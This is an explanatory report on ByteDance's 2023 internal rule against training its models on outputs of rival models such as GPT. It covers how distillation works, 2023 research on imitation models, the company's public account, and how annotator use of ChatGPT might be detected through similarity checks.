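# ByteDance's 2023 internal ban on distilling rival AI models

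## What distillation is, and who is who at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok, forbids its AI researchers to train its models on the outputs of other companies' models, a practice called distillation. In August 2026, several outlets reported that the ban dates from 2023. The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* credited it to the company's founder, Zhang Yiming. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* traced it to an internal requirement in April 2023 to keep material generated by OpenAI's GPT models out of ByteDance's training data. That newsletter piece retells a Chinese journalist's report, which relied on unnamed insiders.

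The date drew attention because, as The Next Web and Pekingnology both pointed out, it comes well before American threats of retaliation gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to avoid distillation. It also fits awkwardly with Alex Heath's *ByteDance is secretly using OpenAI's tech to build a competitor* (2023), which accused ByteDance of distillation. The article, published by The Verge in December, drew on internal documents to report that the company had relied on OpenAI's models while developing its own. Caixin Global (2023) reported that ByteDance replied within days, saying it had put safeguards in place in April. The April date was therefore public before the 2026 articles, but its only sources are ByteDance and people who know its internal affairs. Whether the accusation and the ban can both be true depends partly on what counts as distillation.

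### How distillation works

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Engineers train the model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the tokens in the training text become more probable. In distillation, that text was written by another model, called the teacher, and the model being trained is called the student.

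The method began as a way to shrink models. Kim and Rush wanted translation software small enough for a phone. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), they trained a large translation model, ran it over their training sentences, and trained a small model on its translations. Their best small model ran ten times faster than the large one and lost little in quality.

A company that wants to catch up with a competitor can use almost the same method, with a teacher that the competitor has already paid to train. Engineers first choose prompts, typically ones that require skills their own model lacks, such as mathematics or programming. They send each prompt to the competitor's model, usually through its API (the paid interface by which software sends questions to a model and gets answers back), and save the answers. Then they train the student to predict each answer, token by token,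 from its prompt.

The last step has a simple formula, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, give as the standard starting point for distilling a model that one can reach only through an API. For a single prompt it is:

L = −Σ log p_student(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the prompt, y is the teacher's answer, y_t is the token at position t in that answer, and y_<t is the part of the answer before that token. L is the loss, which training reduces. The sum covers only the tokens of the answer, so the student isn't trained to predict the prompt.

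For example, the teacher might answer the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" with "It is Canberra", which we can treat as three tokens, one per word. Before training, the student might give "It" a probability of 0.5 as the first word, "is" 0.8 after that, and "Canberra" only 0.1, because it gives "Sydney" a higher probability. With natural logarithms, the three terms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, so the loss is about 3.2. "Canberra" contributes more than two thirds of the loss and has the most influence on how training adjusts the parameters. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7, the loss falls to just under 1.

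The student has also become a little more likely to open with "It is", which has nothing to do with Australian geography. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on training small models to operate websites, describes this as a drawback, because a student trained on the teacher's text picks up its phrasing and tone along with its decisions. The same side effect may be a clue to whether a model has had a particular teacher.

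### What an API leaves out

The word "Canberra" is only a small part of what the teacher computed. At that position it might have given Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.07, Melbourne 0.02 and all other tokens together 0.01. Someone who can see those numbers can train the student to reproduce them:

L = −Σ_t Σ_k q_teacher(k | x, y_<t) · log p_student(k | x, y_<t)

The inner sum now runs over every token k in the vocabulary, and q_teacher is the teacher's probability for it. The student minimizes this loss when it also assigns 0.90, 0.07 and 0.02. It then learns how sure the teacher was, and that Sydney is a much more natural mistake than, say, "purple". If only the text is available, the target at that position is 1 for Canberra and 0 for everything else, so the inner sum shrinks to a single term and the loss is the first formula again. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by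 van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), makes the same reduction and notes that the result is ordinary fine-tuning on text that the teacher happened to write.

Matching probabilities requires the teacher's full distribution at every step and a shared tokenizer, the scheme a model uses to split text into tokens. According to *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, models behind an API usually offer neither.

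A company that has only a model's text loses less than one might expect, at least in Kim and Rush's experiments. The single translation they took from the teacher carried on average 1.3% of the teacher's total probability for German and English, and 2.3% for Thai and English. Students trained on these single translations still did better than students trained to match word-by-word probabilities on the German task, and about as well on the Thai one. Translation is a narrow job and these models were small by today's standards, so the result may not hold for a chatbot, but it does show that an API that returns only text can still be a good teacher.

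Both Chen et al. and van Duijn et al. describe another weakness of training on text. During training, the student only continues sentences that the teacher began. In use, it has to continue its own, including the bad ones, so errors accumulate over a long answer. One remedy is to let the student write and have the teacher score the result. The teacher then acts as a grader, which makes it harder to say where distillation stops.

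### Four uses of a competitor's model

The first formula does not depend on who wrote y. If a paid human writes the answers, the calculation is the same, but nobody calls it distillation. A ban on distillation is therefore a ban on certain data, and it works only as well as the company knows where its training text came from. It also does not cover several other things that engineers do with a competitor's model, which people arguing over ByteDance tend to conflate.

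Training on the competitor's answers is distillation in the plain sense, as above.

It is less clear whether labelling counts as distillation. Suppose ByteDance uses GPT to label its own text, for example by marking which of two answers is better, whether a solution is correct, or whether a passage is about medicine. GPT's judgements may then enter the training set even though its sentences don't. Van Duijn and colleagues would count at least some of this as distillation. They include a score derived from the teacher among the signals a student can learn from, and they cite Zephyr, a small model trained partly on stronger models' rankings of answers. The case is much weaker for labels that only help engineers filter out spam. A ByteDance spokesperson told Heath that early GPT data had been used for "annotating the model". This was not a denial of distillation, because whether annotation counts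 depends on what the labels were and how ByteDance used them.

Evaluation means running both models on the same test, or having the competitor's model grade the other's answers, which researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". Neither method changes a model's parameters, so evaluation is not distillation. The competitor's model does have some influence if a team keeps whichever version of its own model gets the best grades, but one grade per answer carries far less information than the hundreds of tokens in a full reply.

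The last use is what APIs are for. An app passes a customer's question to GPT and shows the customer the reply. ByteDance said in 2023 that it did this in some products outside China. The practice becomes distillation only if someone stores the replies and later trains a model on them.

OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models. Heath treated using them to evaluate ByteDance's own model as a breach too, so on his reading a company could violate the contract even if it never trained on GPT's outputs.

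### Whose model is the teacher

So far the teacher has been a proprietary model, one that outsiders can use only through its owner's service. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude are examples. The owner sees every query and can set conditions or close an account.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anybody can download and run on their own computers. The most important example for ByteDance is Kimi K3, a model of 2.8 trillion parameters that the much smaller Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The Chinese commentator 胡说成理 (2026), in *反蒸馏*, argues that ByteDance could have distilled K3 without breaking any terms of service, opening any false accounts or letting anyone abroad count its queries. Pekingnology is more careful about the legal side, which it says depends on the licence. Anyone who runs a model on their own servers can also read its probabilities,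 and so can use the second formula wherever the tokenizers can be reconciled. An open-weight competitor could therefore be a more informative teacher than a proprietary one of the same quality. The wider policy that ByteDance introduced after an internal meeting in July 2026 rules out distilling either kind.

ByteDance is the only major Chinese AI company whose language models are almost all proprietary, according to a report by The Information relayed in *消息称张一鸣反对通过蒸馏手段来提升字节 AI 模型能力* (杨, 2026). The exceptions include the Seed-OSS models, which ByteDance released openly in August 2025.

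The last kind is self-distillation, where the teacher and student belong to the same company. A large in-house model may train a small one, or a model may train on its own best work. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a method called STaR, in which a model writes out its reasoning for many problems. Engineers keep only the attempts that reach the right answer, and the model trains on those. The model improves because its answers are checked, without any knowledge from a competitor. 胡说成理 calls in-house distillation the daily practice of every leading laboratory, and Pekingnology reports that ByteDance's policy permits it. So TechNode (2026) was right to caution that the first report of the July meeting did not describe a company-wide ban on every form of distillation.

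### The company and its people

ByteDance, founded in 2012, runs TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. It formed Seed, its research team for large language models, in early 2023, after the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*. The effort was codenamed Project Seed that year. The team lists language, speech, vision and computing infrastructure among its subjects, and says its models support more than 50 applications (ByteDance Seed, 2025).

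The best known of these is Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot for China, which it launched in the second half of 2023. The Next Web reports that Doubao had 345 million monthly users by March 2026, more than twice as many as Alibaba's Qwen. ByteDance told Caixin Global (2026) that in July its language-model business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $4 billion a year.

Zhang Yiming founded ByteDance and ran it until 2021. In the letter announcing his departure as chief executive, which ByteDance (2021) published, he admitted that he had not kept up with machine learning since 2017 and that in technology meetings "I actually struggle to keep up with the discussion". He gave up the chairmanship some months later. South China Morning Post's *AI takes priority at TikTok owner ByteDance*, from early 2024, cites Chinese reporting that he had spent most of his energy in 2023 on AI and still had great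 influence over strategy, and Heath wrote that he followed Project Seed closely. Zhang, who headlines say banned distillation in 2023, was by then neither chief executive nor chairman, though people at the company plainly still listened to him.

Liang Rubo, a co-founder who had previously run human resources, took over as chief executive and still holds the post.

Zhu Wenjia is the person closest to the models. According to Heath, Zhu, then ByteDance's head of search, led Project Seed and reported to Yang Zhenyuan, the company's top engineering executive. Zhu's authority narrowed in February 2025, when ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google to head basic research. Wu reported directly to Liang, and TechNode (2025) relayed a Chinese report that several of Zhu's technical leaders moved to Wu. By December 2026 Zhu was speaking in public for Seed's management, and *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (王, 2026)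 describes Zhu as in charge of post-training for ByteDance's large models. In post-training, engineers take a model already trained on a vast amount of raw text and tune it on chosen answers and feedback. If ByteDance used a competitor's answers, they would most naturally go in at this stage.

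## Early 2023: what training on ChatGPT's answers could and could not do

ByteDance says its ban dates from April 2023. If so, it came before abstaining from distillation "became politically useful", as The Next Web put it. How much the company gave up depends on how useful GPT's answers were to a developer at that point. Academic researchers were testing this at the time, and they published two of their most encouraging results in March 2023.

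### Two cheap chatbots

A base model, a language model that has not yet been through post-training, is bad at following instructions and tends to ramble or repeat itself. Turning it into a chatbot takes a set of instructions paired with good answers. People can write these pairs, but *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that this takes creativity to think up new tasks and expertise to solve them.

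Their solution was to have OpenAI's GPT-3 write most of the training data. They wrote 175 tasks by hand, showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time as examples, and had it produce new ones, discarding any that closely resembled a task they already had. GPT-3 then wrote the answers. This produced 52,000 instructions, but when one of them checked a sample of 200, only 58% of the answers were acceptable. Training GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on a test of unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. A version that OpenAI had trained with human annotations scored 40.8.

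In that experiment the teacher and the student were the same model. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), released at Stanford in March 2023, used one company's model to teach another's. The teacher was text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, and the student was the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model that Meta had just released to researchers. The Stanford team paid OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 examples. Training took three hours on eight A100 chips, which would cost less than $100 at most cloud providers. In a blind comparison, five of the authors preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the teacher's 89 times.

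The tie is less impressive than it sounds because the judges were Alpaca's own makers, the test used everyday requests such as writing emails and social media posts, and a reader can like an answer without checking it. The team acknowledged that Alpaca seemed to make things up more often than its teacher. For instance, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, an answer that has been out of date since 1974. The team also prohibited commercial use of Alpaca, partly because of OpenAI's clause against developing competing models, so anyone in the field who read the announcement knew about the clause by mid-March.

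Seventeen days later, LMSYS, a group of researchers centred on the University of California, Berkeley, released *Vicuna* (2023). LMSYS gathered its training data without OpenAI's API, by collecting about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on a website called ShareGPT. These contained real questions with long answers, often over several turns. Training the 13-billion-parameter LaMA on them cost around $300. LMSYS had GPT-4 mark the answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna got 638 points to ChatGPT's 693, or 92% of ChatGPT's score. LMSYS rounded this to "90%" in its announcement and called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". It also acknowledged that Vicuna was poor at mathematics and reasoning, and that GPT-4 was not a very good judge of mathematics or code.

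Vicuna also showed that a company could build a training set from GPT's answers without opening an OpenAI account, by downloading answers other people had posted. A rule against GPT-generated data, such as ByteDance's, therefore has to cover more than the company's own API traffic.

In the same month, the Chinese project BELLE published *Exploring the Impact of Instruction Data Scaling on Large Language Models* (2023), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model on sets of up to two million Chinese instructions. *An Empirical Study of Instruction-tuning Large Language Models in Chinese* (2023), by another team, later tested BELLE's data alongside other Chinese datasets and found that data made with ChatGPT raised a model's instruction-following score by 3.1 to 11 points. The improvement was mainly in open-ended tasks such as brainstorming, and scores fell significantly on tasks where the model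 had to find an answer in a given text.

### What the raters missed

In May, a month after ByteDance says it introduced its rule, another Berkeley team published the best-known argument against training models on ChatGPT's answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) asked whether models trained this way, such as Vicuna, were catching up with ChatGPT or only sounded like it.

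They gathered about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord. They then varied the amount of this mixture used for training, from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, and the size of the base model, using GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion.

About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's, again without knowing which was which, and rated around 70% of the best student's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The team had left out programming questions because it didn't think crowd workers could judge them reliably. Beyond a certain amount, more training data did little to improve the ratings, but a bigger base model kept improving them.

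The results on automatic tests were very different. The team used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; HumanEval, which tests the ability to write short working programs; and Natural Questions, which tests knowledge of facts like those found in Wikipedia. Training on the mixture improved none of these scores, and some fell. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31.

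The same base model did much better with a narrower set of data. The team had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and a student trained on these scored 27, closing 7 of the 11 points between LLaMA and ChatGPT. Some of that gain may come from format. The test gives credit only for an exact match, which favors a model that has learned to answer in a few words over one that has learned to write a paragraph. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that the mixture's conversational style was poorly suited to the tests. *The False Promise* may therefore understate what its general-purpose students knew.

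There is strong evidence that LLaMA picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before training on ChatGPT's answers and 81% of the time after training on 150 million tokens of them. ChatGPT itself, answering a second time, used a list again in 83% of cases. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 99% after the first 20 million tokens. In one example, ChatGPT and a student model each explain the difference between two machine-learning algorithms. Both open with an overview, list the differences and close with a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation is mostly right and the student's is wrong throughout.

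Gudibande and colleagues point to quantity to explain why style transfers so much more easily than knowledge. A base model gets its knowledge from pretraining, and the teacher's answers add perhaps a thousandth as much text. A few thousand examples are enough to teach the teacher's habits of phrasing and layout because nearly every answer contains them, while a particular fact may appear once or never. Gudibande and colleagues also repeat a warning from the researcher John Schulman and others that training a student to give answers it lacks the knowledge for teaches it to guess.

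### Later tests were kinder

Two papers from June 2023 complicate the verdict. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), members of the Vicuna team trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different amounts of ShareGPT data. GPT-4 graded the model's conversational ability at 2.74 out of 10 before training and 5.95 after training on 3,000 selected conversations. Using the whole collection added almost nothing more. That result agrees with *The False Promise*. But the MMLU score kept rising with more data, from 35.2 for the base model to 37.3 with the small selection and 47.1 with the whole collection. The larger Vicuna scored 52.1, well below the 70.0 of GPT-3.5, the family of models behind the original ChatGPT.

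Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, ran a broader comparison. They trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each of twelve datasets in turn, some written by people and some by OpenAI's models, and then on mixtures of them. The most relevant scores are these:

| LLaMA 13B trained on | Knowledge (MMLU) | School maths | Questions in 11 languages | Code, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
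| no further data | 42.3 | 14.5 | 43.2 | 28.6 |
| Alpaca's data | 45.0 | 9.5 | 31.1 | 29.9 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 30.5 | 34.1 |
| human-written mixture | 50.2 | 38.5 | 47.0 | 25.0 |
| human and GPT mixture | 49.3 | 40.5 | 45.6 | 35.9 |
| *ChatGPT, for comparison* | 67.9 | 76.0 | 51.9 | 88.4 |

Training on ShareGPT closed about a quarter of the gap with ChatGPT on knowledge, a fifth on maths and a tenth on code, but made the model much worse in other languages. Gudibande and colleagues had found much smaller gains, roughly "close to nothing". It is unclear from the papers why similar data gave such different results. In response to the earlier study, Wang and colleagues agreed that student models were nowhere near the best proprietary models, but thought that copied answers could bring large improvements if they covered a wide enough range of skills.

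A company that avoided GPT's answers could still train on the human-written mixture. That mixture matched ShareGPT on knowledge and clearly beat it on maths, so a developer didn't need GPT's answers on these two tests. It did worse on code and much worse in conversation. GPT-4 preferred the ShareGPT student to text-davinci-003 in 70.5% of comparisons, but preferred the student trained on human data in only 35.0%. This is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because GPT-4's preferences correlated almost perfectly (0.96) with the number of different words in an answer. But Wang and colleagues also asked human judges, who found that adding the GPT-written data helped a lot.

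Several of the datasets made LLaMA worse at something it could already do, and newer models have had the same problem. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small Qwen model was trained on two versions of the same responses, one rewritten by GPT-4.1 and one by Qwen itself. The model kept more of its score on a hard science test when it was trained on its own rewrites. Using a stronger teacher did not remove the effect, so the damage seems to come from how much the text differs from the student's own writing.

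### Explanations and textbooks

The student models in *The False Promise* learned mostly from ordinary chat, in which ChatGPT often gives an answer without showing how to reach it. Microsoft tried to improve on this with Orca, also in 2023, a 13-billion-parameter model trained, according to 胡说成理, on GPT-4's complete chains of reasoning. Under the loss formula, the student then has to predict every step of the reasoning, where before it might have had only a conclusion to copy.

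Wang and colleagues' results give some independent support for the idea. They trained LLaMA on 100,000 examples with worked steps written by people, and its maths score rose from 14.5 to 40.0. None of the GPT-written datasets, used alone, got it above 27.0. This is consistent with *The False Promise*, which also found that a student model improves at whatever its training data concentrates on. Orca applied that to reasoning, which is much more valuable to copy than trivia. It was also an early form of copying reasoning traces, a practice Seed's researchers would argue over from 2025.

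Another Microsoft project went further in programming alone. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced phi-1, a programming model with only 1.3 billion parameters. It was trained on 6 billion tokens of carefully selected web text and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises that GPT-3.5 had written for the project. It solved 50.6% of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt. Wang and colleagues' largest student on the mixed data, with fifty times as many parameters, solved 49.4% when it had ten attempts at each. The selected web text presumably contributed to phi-1's score, so the result can't be attributed to GPT-3.5 alone. Still, by June 2023 a developer had good reason to think that text written by a teacher model specifically for training could teach a real skill.

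### What it was worth to a company with its own model

The students and professors who ran these experiments had to use whatever base model Meta gave them, but ByteDance was training its own. For such a company, *The False Promise* is much more encouraging than its title suggests. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation is "highly effective" for a developer that has a powerful base model and wants to avoid expensive annotation. If two companies have equally good base models, they wrote, either can easily copy the other's manner. Wang and colleagues' results also show how much the base model matters. When they replaced the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with its successor and kept the training data the same, the average score rose from 38.3 to 45.7.

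The savings were large in percentage terms. Alpaca's examples cost less than a cent each. *Chinese-Vicuna* (2025) puts the cost of Guanaco, a multilingual set of 534,530 examples, at $6,000, or just over a cent each. A student model could also learn from its teacher to avoid toxic text. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA produced toxic text 82.6% of the time when prompted to, and 2.5% after training on ShareGPT. Training on one of the human-written sets lowered the figure to 5.2%, so GPT's answers were again convenient but not necessary.

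Using ChatGPT to label data could also save money. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), first posted in March 2023, reports a test in which ChatGPT sorted 6,183 tweets and news articles by topic, relevance and stance. Measured against trained research assistants' labels, ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers. Each label cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the crowd workers' price. The texts all concerned politics or content moderation, and ChatGPT's accuracy on one batch of recent tweets was only 59%, so an engineer would have wanted to check it on other material.

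Preference labels, which mark the better of two answers, are more central to building a chatbot because developers use them to train the model towards what people like. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulated these judgements with OpenAI's models for $6 per thousand, a fiftieth of the human price. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other (66%).

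At those rates, a million comparisons would cost $6,000 from a model and about $300,000 from people. ByteDance could easily have paid either, so the money can't have been decisive. The greater attraction was probably speed, since a team can send a million requests to an API without first recruiting and training anyone. Meta, also a large company, took the slower route. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta relied on human annotators for both the example answers and the preferences, and gave them detailed written instructions.

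### Was the rule early?

When ByteDance banned distillation, the method was already useful for getting a presentable chatbot quickly. By the end of March 2023, an engineer in Beijing could have read about Alpaca and Vicuna, seen Chinese developers doing the same thing at a larger scale, and learned that ChatGPT labelled text better than paid workers. If ByteDance did adopt its rule in April, it did so when the published evidence was most favourable to distillation and before *The False Promise* appeared, so it can't have relied on that study to conclude that the method didn't work.

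The claim is better supported for frontier ability. Wang and colleagues found that the best of their student models on each test averaged 87% of ChatGPT's performance and 73% of GPT-4's. The gap was much wider in code, where GPT-4 scored 94.1 and their best student 56.2. Phi-1 and Orca suggested ways to narrow the gap for particular skills, but both came from a company with a close relationship to OpenAI, and neither was a general method for catching up with GPT-4. Teacher models have since become more valuable. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in February 2026, calls model-written training data arguably AI researchers' most useful tool for day-to-day improvements, and rates Claude as a far more valuable teacher of multi-step computer work than its earlier versions. In April 2023, therefore, most of what ByteDance would give up by keeping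 the rule was still to come.

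## April to September 2023: the rule against GPT data and how it was checked

ByteDance didn't announce the rule when it adopted it. Outsiders first read about it on 17 December 2023, when the company gave reporters its account, two days after Heath's article appeared in The Verge. Xu (2023), in *ByteDance to Ensure It Is Following Usage Terms*, attributes the account to a ByteDance manager who had spoken to The Paper, a Chinese news site. Jiang (2023), in *TikTok owner ByteDance says use of OpenAI technology in compliance*, reports a separate company statement to the South China Morning Post. The fullest text is a list of four points in an article by Machine Heart, a Chinese outlet that covers AI.

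All these versions come from ByteDance, eight months after the events of April. OpenAI had just suspended the company's account, so ByteDance had a strong incentive to show that it had corrected the problem early.

### ByteDance's account

According to the statement, ByteDance's technical team was only starting to explore large models at the beginning of 2023, and some engineers used GPT's API in experimental research on a smaller model. The company said it never offered this test model to outsiders or planned to launch it, but didn't explain what GPT contributed. Pekingnology reported in 2026 that the engineers had used data generated through the API, which sounds like the Alpaca method or something close to it.

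ByteDance said that in April it introduced checks on how employees called the GPT API, after which the experiments stopped. It said its model team also set a rule that month to keep GPT-generated data out of the training set, and engineers received training in OpenAI's terms of service. ByteDance did not mention Zhang Yiming, who gets the credit for the rule in later headlines.

The versions differ slightly on the API checks. In Xu's version, the team stopped the experiments after checking OpenAI's terms, which suggests that some engineers read the contract. According to Machine Heart, the company introduced "specification checks" on API calls, and according to Jiang, it introduced a protocol, so Xu's wording is probably a loose translation.

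ByteDance didn't describe these checks, but the way it bought access suggests what they could catch. TechNode's *OpenAI suspends ByteDance's access to ChatGPT after it reportedly violates usage terms* (2023) reports that most of the company's GPT use went through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. A company that buys access centrally can require each team to state its purpose, and can log what the team sends and how much, but it can't see an employee using ChatGPT on a private phone or downloading other people's conversations from ShareGPT.

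According to Heath, a Google researcher quit in protest in 2023 because colleagues were trying to use ChatGPT conversations collected on a website, although nobody at Google had misused OpenAI's API. ByteDance's rule would have forbidden downloading those conversations, because it applied to the data rather than the API account.

The rule was not to add GPT data. It is less clear when ByteDance removed the GPT data it already had. Jodi Seth, the spokesperson who told Heath about "annotating the model", also said that the company had removed this data from its training set around the middle of 2023. The team may have stopped adding GPT data in April and taken two or three months to remove the old material, or people may have ignored the rule until the summer. Seth's account fits less well with the claim that the early work involved only a small experimental model, because she was describing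 Project Seed, the main effort.

In September, ByteDance carried out another internal inspection. For example, the company said staff sampled data in batches and tested how similar it was to GPT's writing, to prevent data labelers from using GPT privately. It did not disclose how many samples it took, what counted as too similar, or what it found. In December, it promised a further "comprehensive review" within days.

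### Does anyone else confirm it?

Two articles from August 2026 repeat the April date and attribute it to insiders. One, by Pekingnology, summarizes a report by the Chinese outlet Guixinren. The other, *赌注十万亿* (高允毅, 2026), written for the technology site Leiphone, cites someone close to Seed.

These accounts add less independent evidence than they seem to. Guixinren's account, as Pekingnology gives it, makes the same points as the 2023 statement in the same order, including the smaller model and the annotators who might have used GPT privately. The insiders may have remembered all this independently, but it is at least as likely that they or the reporter relied on the old statement.

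高允毅 also quotes an executive at another large Chinese company, who said that ByteDance distilled at first and that Zhang later decided it had to take the longer road. An executive at a competitor has no obvious reason to flatter ByteDance, and the account roughly fits the company's admission that some engineers used GPT early on. But the executive gave no date and may have been repeating industry gossip.

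The best outside evidence that ByteDance had a rule comes from Heath, the journalist who accused the company. He saw internal documents ordering the Seed team to stop using GPT-generated text, but he dated the order only to "a few months" before December.

### What the rule covered

In Machine Heart's text, data generated by GPT "should not be added to the ByteDance model's training data set". The rule therefore covered only GPT-generated data that was going to be used for training. Pandaily's *ByteDance Clarifies Use of OpenAI Services Amidst Violation Allegations* and Xu both word the rule slightly more narrowly, limiting it to the training data of large models. Under that wording, the small experimental model would have been exempt, and only the API checks would have hindered the experiments.

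This is much narrower than a ban on distilling rival models, which is how The Next Web described the 2023 policy in its headline.

ByteDance openly continued to use GPT for evaluation, telling Jiang that its engineers still used OpenAI's API and some other companies' models "to a very limited extent" in testing, for example to benchmark scores. A spokesperson repeated this to CNN two days later, as Laura He reported in *TikTok parent ByteDance says it's using OpenAI technology*. The order Heath saw seems to have been broader, since it banned GPT text from "any stage of model development". Read strictly, that would rule out having GPT write reference answers for a test. Either the internal order was stricter than the rule ByteDance described in public, or the team didn't read it so strictly.

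Seth's statement suggests that ByteDance counted GPT's labels as GPT data. She called material used to annotate the model "GPT-generated data" and said the company had removed it. It is unclear whether engineers could still use GPT's scores to decide which human-written documents to keep.

ByteDance did not mention training on the outputs of any other company's models. Alternatives existed by April, since Anthropic had released Claude and Baidu had presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023. ByteDance evidently had access to some of them, given what it told Jiang about testing. Its statement refers throughout to OpenAI's terms of use, which would explain the omission.

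The rule also didn't mention open-weight models, such as Vicuna, which had learned to answer from ChatGPT's conversations. On a literal reading, training data that an engineer generated with Vicuna would not be "data generated by the GPT model", although much of GPT's manner would come through. Pekingnology reports that shortly before the July 2026 meeting, researchers proposed distilling only open-weight models as a compromise, which suggests that not everyone had understood the 2023 rule to exclude them.

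It is also unclear who had to follow the rule. The requirement came from "the model team", and ByteDance had other researchers. In the podcast *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, Zhang Chi, who joined ByteDance in 2025, describes an older research group, ByteDance AI Lab, which the company later dismantled and whose members moved to Seed by various routes. The 2023 statement does not show whether the requirement also applied to researchers in that lab or to engineers building small models for a single product.

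The Chinese outlet Zhineng Yongxian (智能涌现) later wrote that Seed adopted "no distillation" at its founding. This account is broader than ByteDance's own because it isn't limited to GPT, and vaguer because people disagree about when Seed began. Heath wrote in December 2023 that Project Seed had started about a year earlier, while Zhang Chi guesses that it officially launched in late 2023 or 2024. If Seed was founded when Heath says the project started, it had the principle during the months when, by ByteDance's admission, engineers were using GPT data. If Zhang Chi's guess is right, the principle came months after the April requirement. "At its founding" may just mean "very early", in which case the account supports an early rule but not the April date.

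### The trouble with annotators

The April training was for engineers, but hired annotators write much of the text used in post-training. Their work is added to the training set as human writing, and engineers have little reason to doubt that a person wrote it.

An annotator who has to write fifty careful answers a day has an obvious temptation to use ChatGPT, which can write each one in seconds. The result will probably be longer, tidier and more fluent than what a tired person would produce. Gilardi and colleagues' experiment with tweets and news articles suggested that ChatGPT may even be more accurate than paid workers on some labelling tasks. The supervisor sees good work, and the company unintentionally distils GPT while paying human rates for the answers.

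The size of the workforce makes this harder to control. *10万亿参数大模型还没影，字节先造了个一级部门* (超聚焦, 2026) relays reports that ByteDance often has ten or more data staff behind each algorithm engineer, and that more than a thousand people evaluate data for its video model Seedance alone. These figures are for 2026, and the operation was surely smaller in 2023. But the article also says the company used to find a few contractors to do its labelling. An internal rule doesn't automatically reach a contractor's employees, who never attended the training session and may not know the rule exists.

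The API checks would not have detected the annotators' GPT answers, because the annotators did not need ByteDance's API account to get them. ByteDance had to examine the text to find these answers.

### Training data or model outputs?

Accounts of the September inspection disagree about which text ByteDance examined. In Machine Heart's version of the statement, staff sampled training data. Pekingnology, summarizing Guixinren, reports that staff sampled the outputs of ByteDance's models and compared them with GPT's responses.

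Training data is more likely, because Machine Heart printed the company's statement at the time, while Pekingnology summarized in English a Chinese report that appeared almost three years later. The stated purpose also fits training data better. A manager who suspects annotators of pasting in ChatGPT's answers would naturally read what they handed in. Examining the model they helped to train is less direct and can't identify the annotator.

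ByteDance could have done both. A test of outputs could have revealed GPT's influence from any source, including data that nobody had thought to sample, but the results would have been difficult to interpret. A model that opens its answers with an overview and closes them with a summary may have learned this from GPT, or from annotators who were told to write that way.

### How a similarity check can work

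ByteDance has not published its method. There are several standard ways to do such a check, and each fails in its own way.

The simplest is to look for shared phrases. An engineer takes the question that the annotator answered, sends it to GPT, and compares the two answers. Let T(a) be the set of three-word sequences in the annotator's answer and T(g) the set in GPT's. The overlap is then:

overlap = |T(a) ∩ T(g)| / |T(a)|

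If the annotator wrote "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and GPT wrote "Canberra is the capital of Australia", two of the annotator's four three-word sequences, "the capital of" and "capital of Australia", also occur in GPT's sentence. This 50% overlap isn't evidence of copying, because there are few ways to answer the question. A shared run of a dozen words in answers of several hundred words is much more suspicious. Chinese has no spaces between words, so an engineer would count runs of characters or first use software to divide the text into words.

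GPT picks its tokens partly at random, so it won't give the engineer the same answer it gave the annotator. The engineer can ask several times and keep the closest match, but an annotator who changes the wording will still get past the check. The check also requires sending GPT many questions, so ByteDance would have needed the API to enforce its rule against GPT data.

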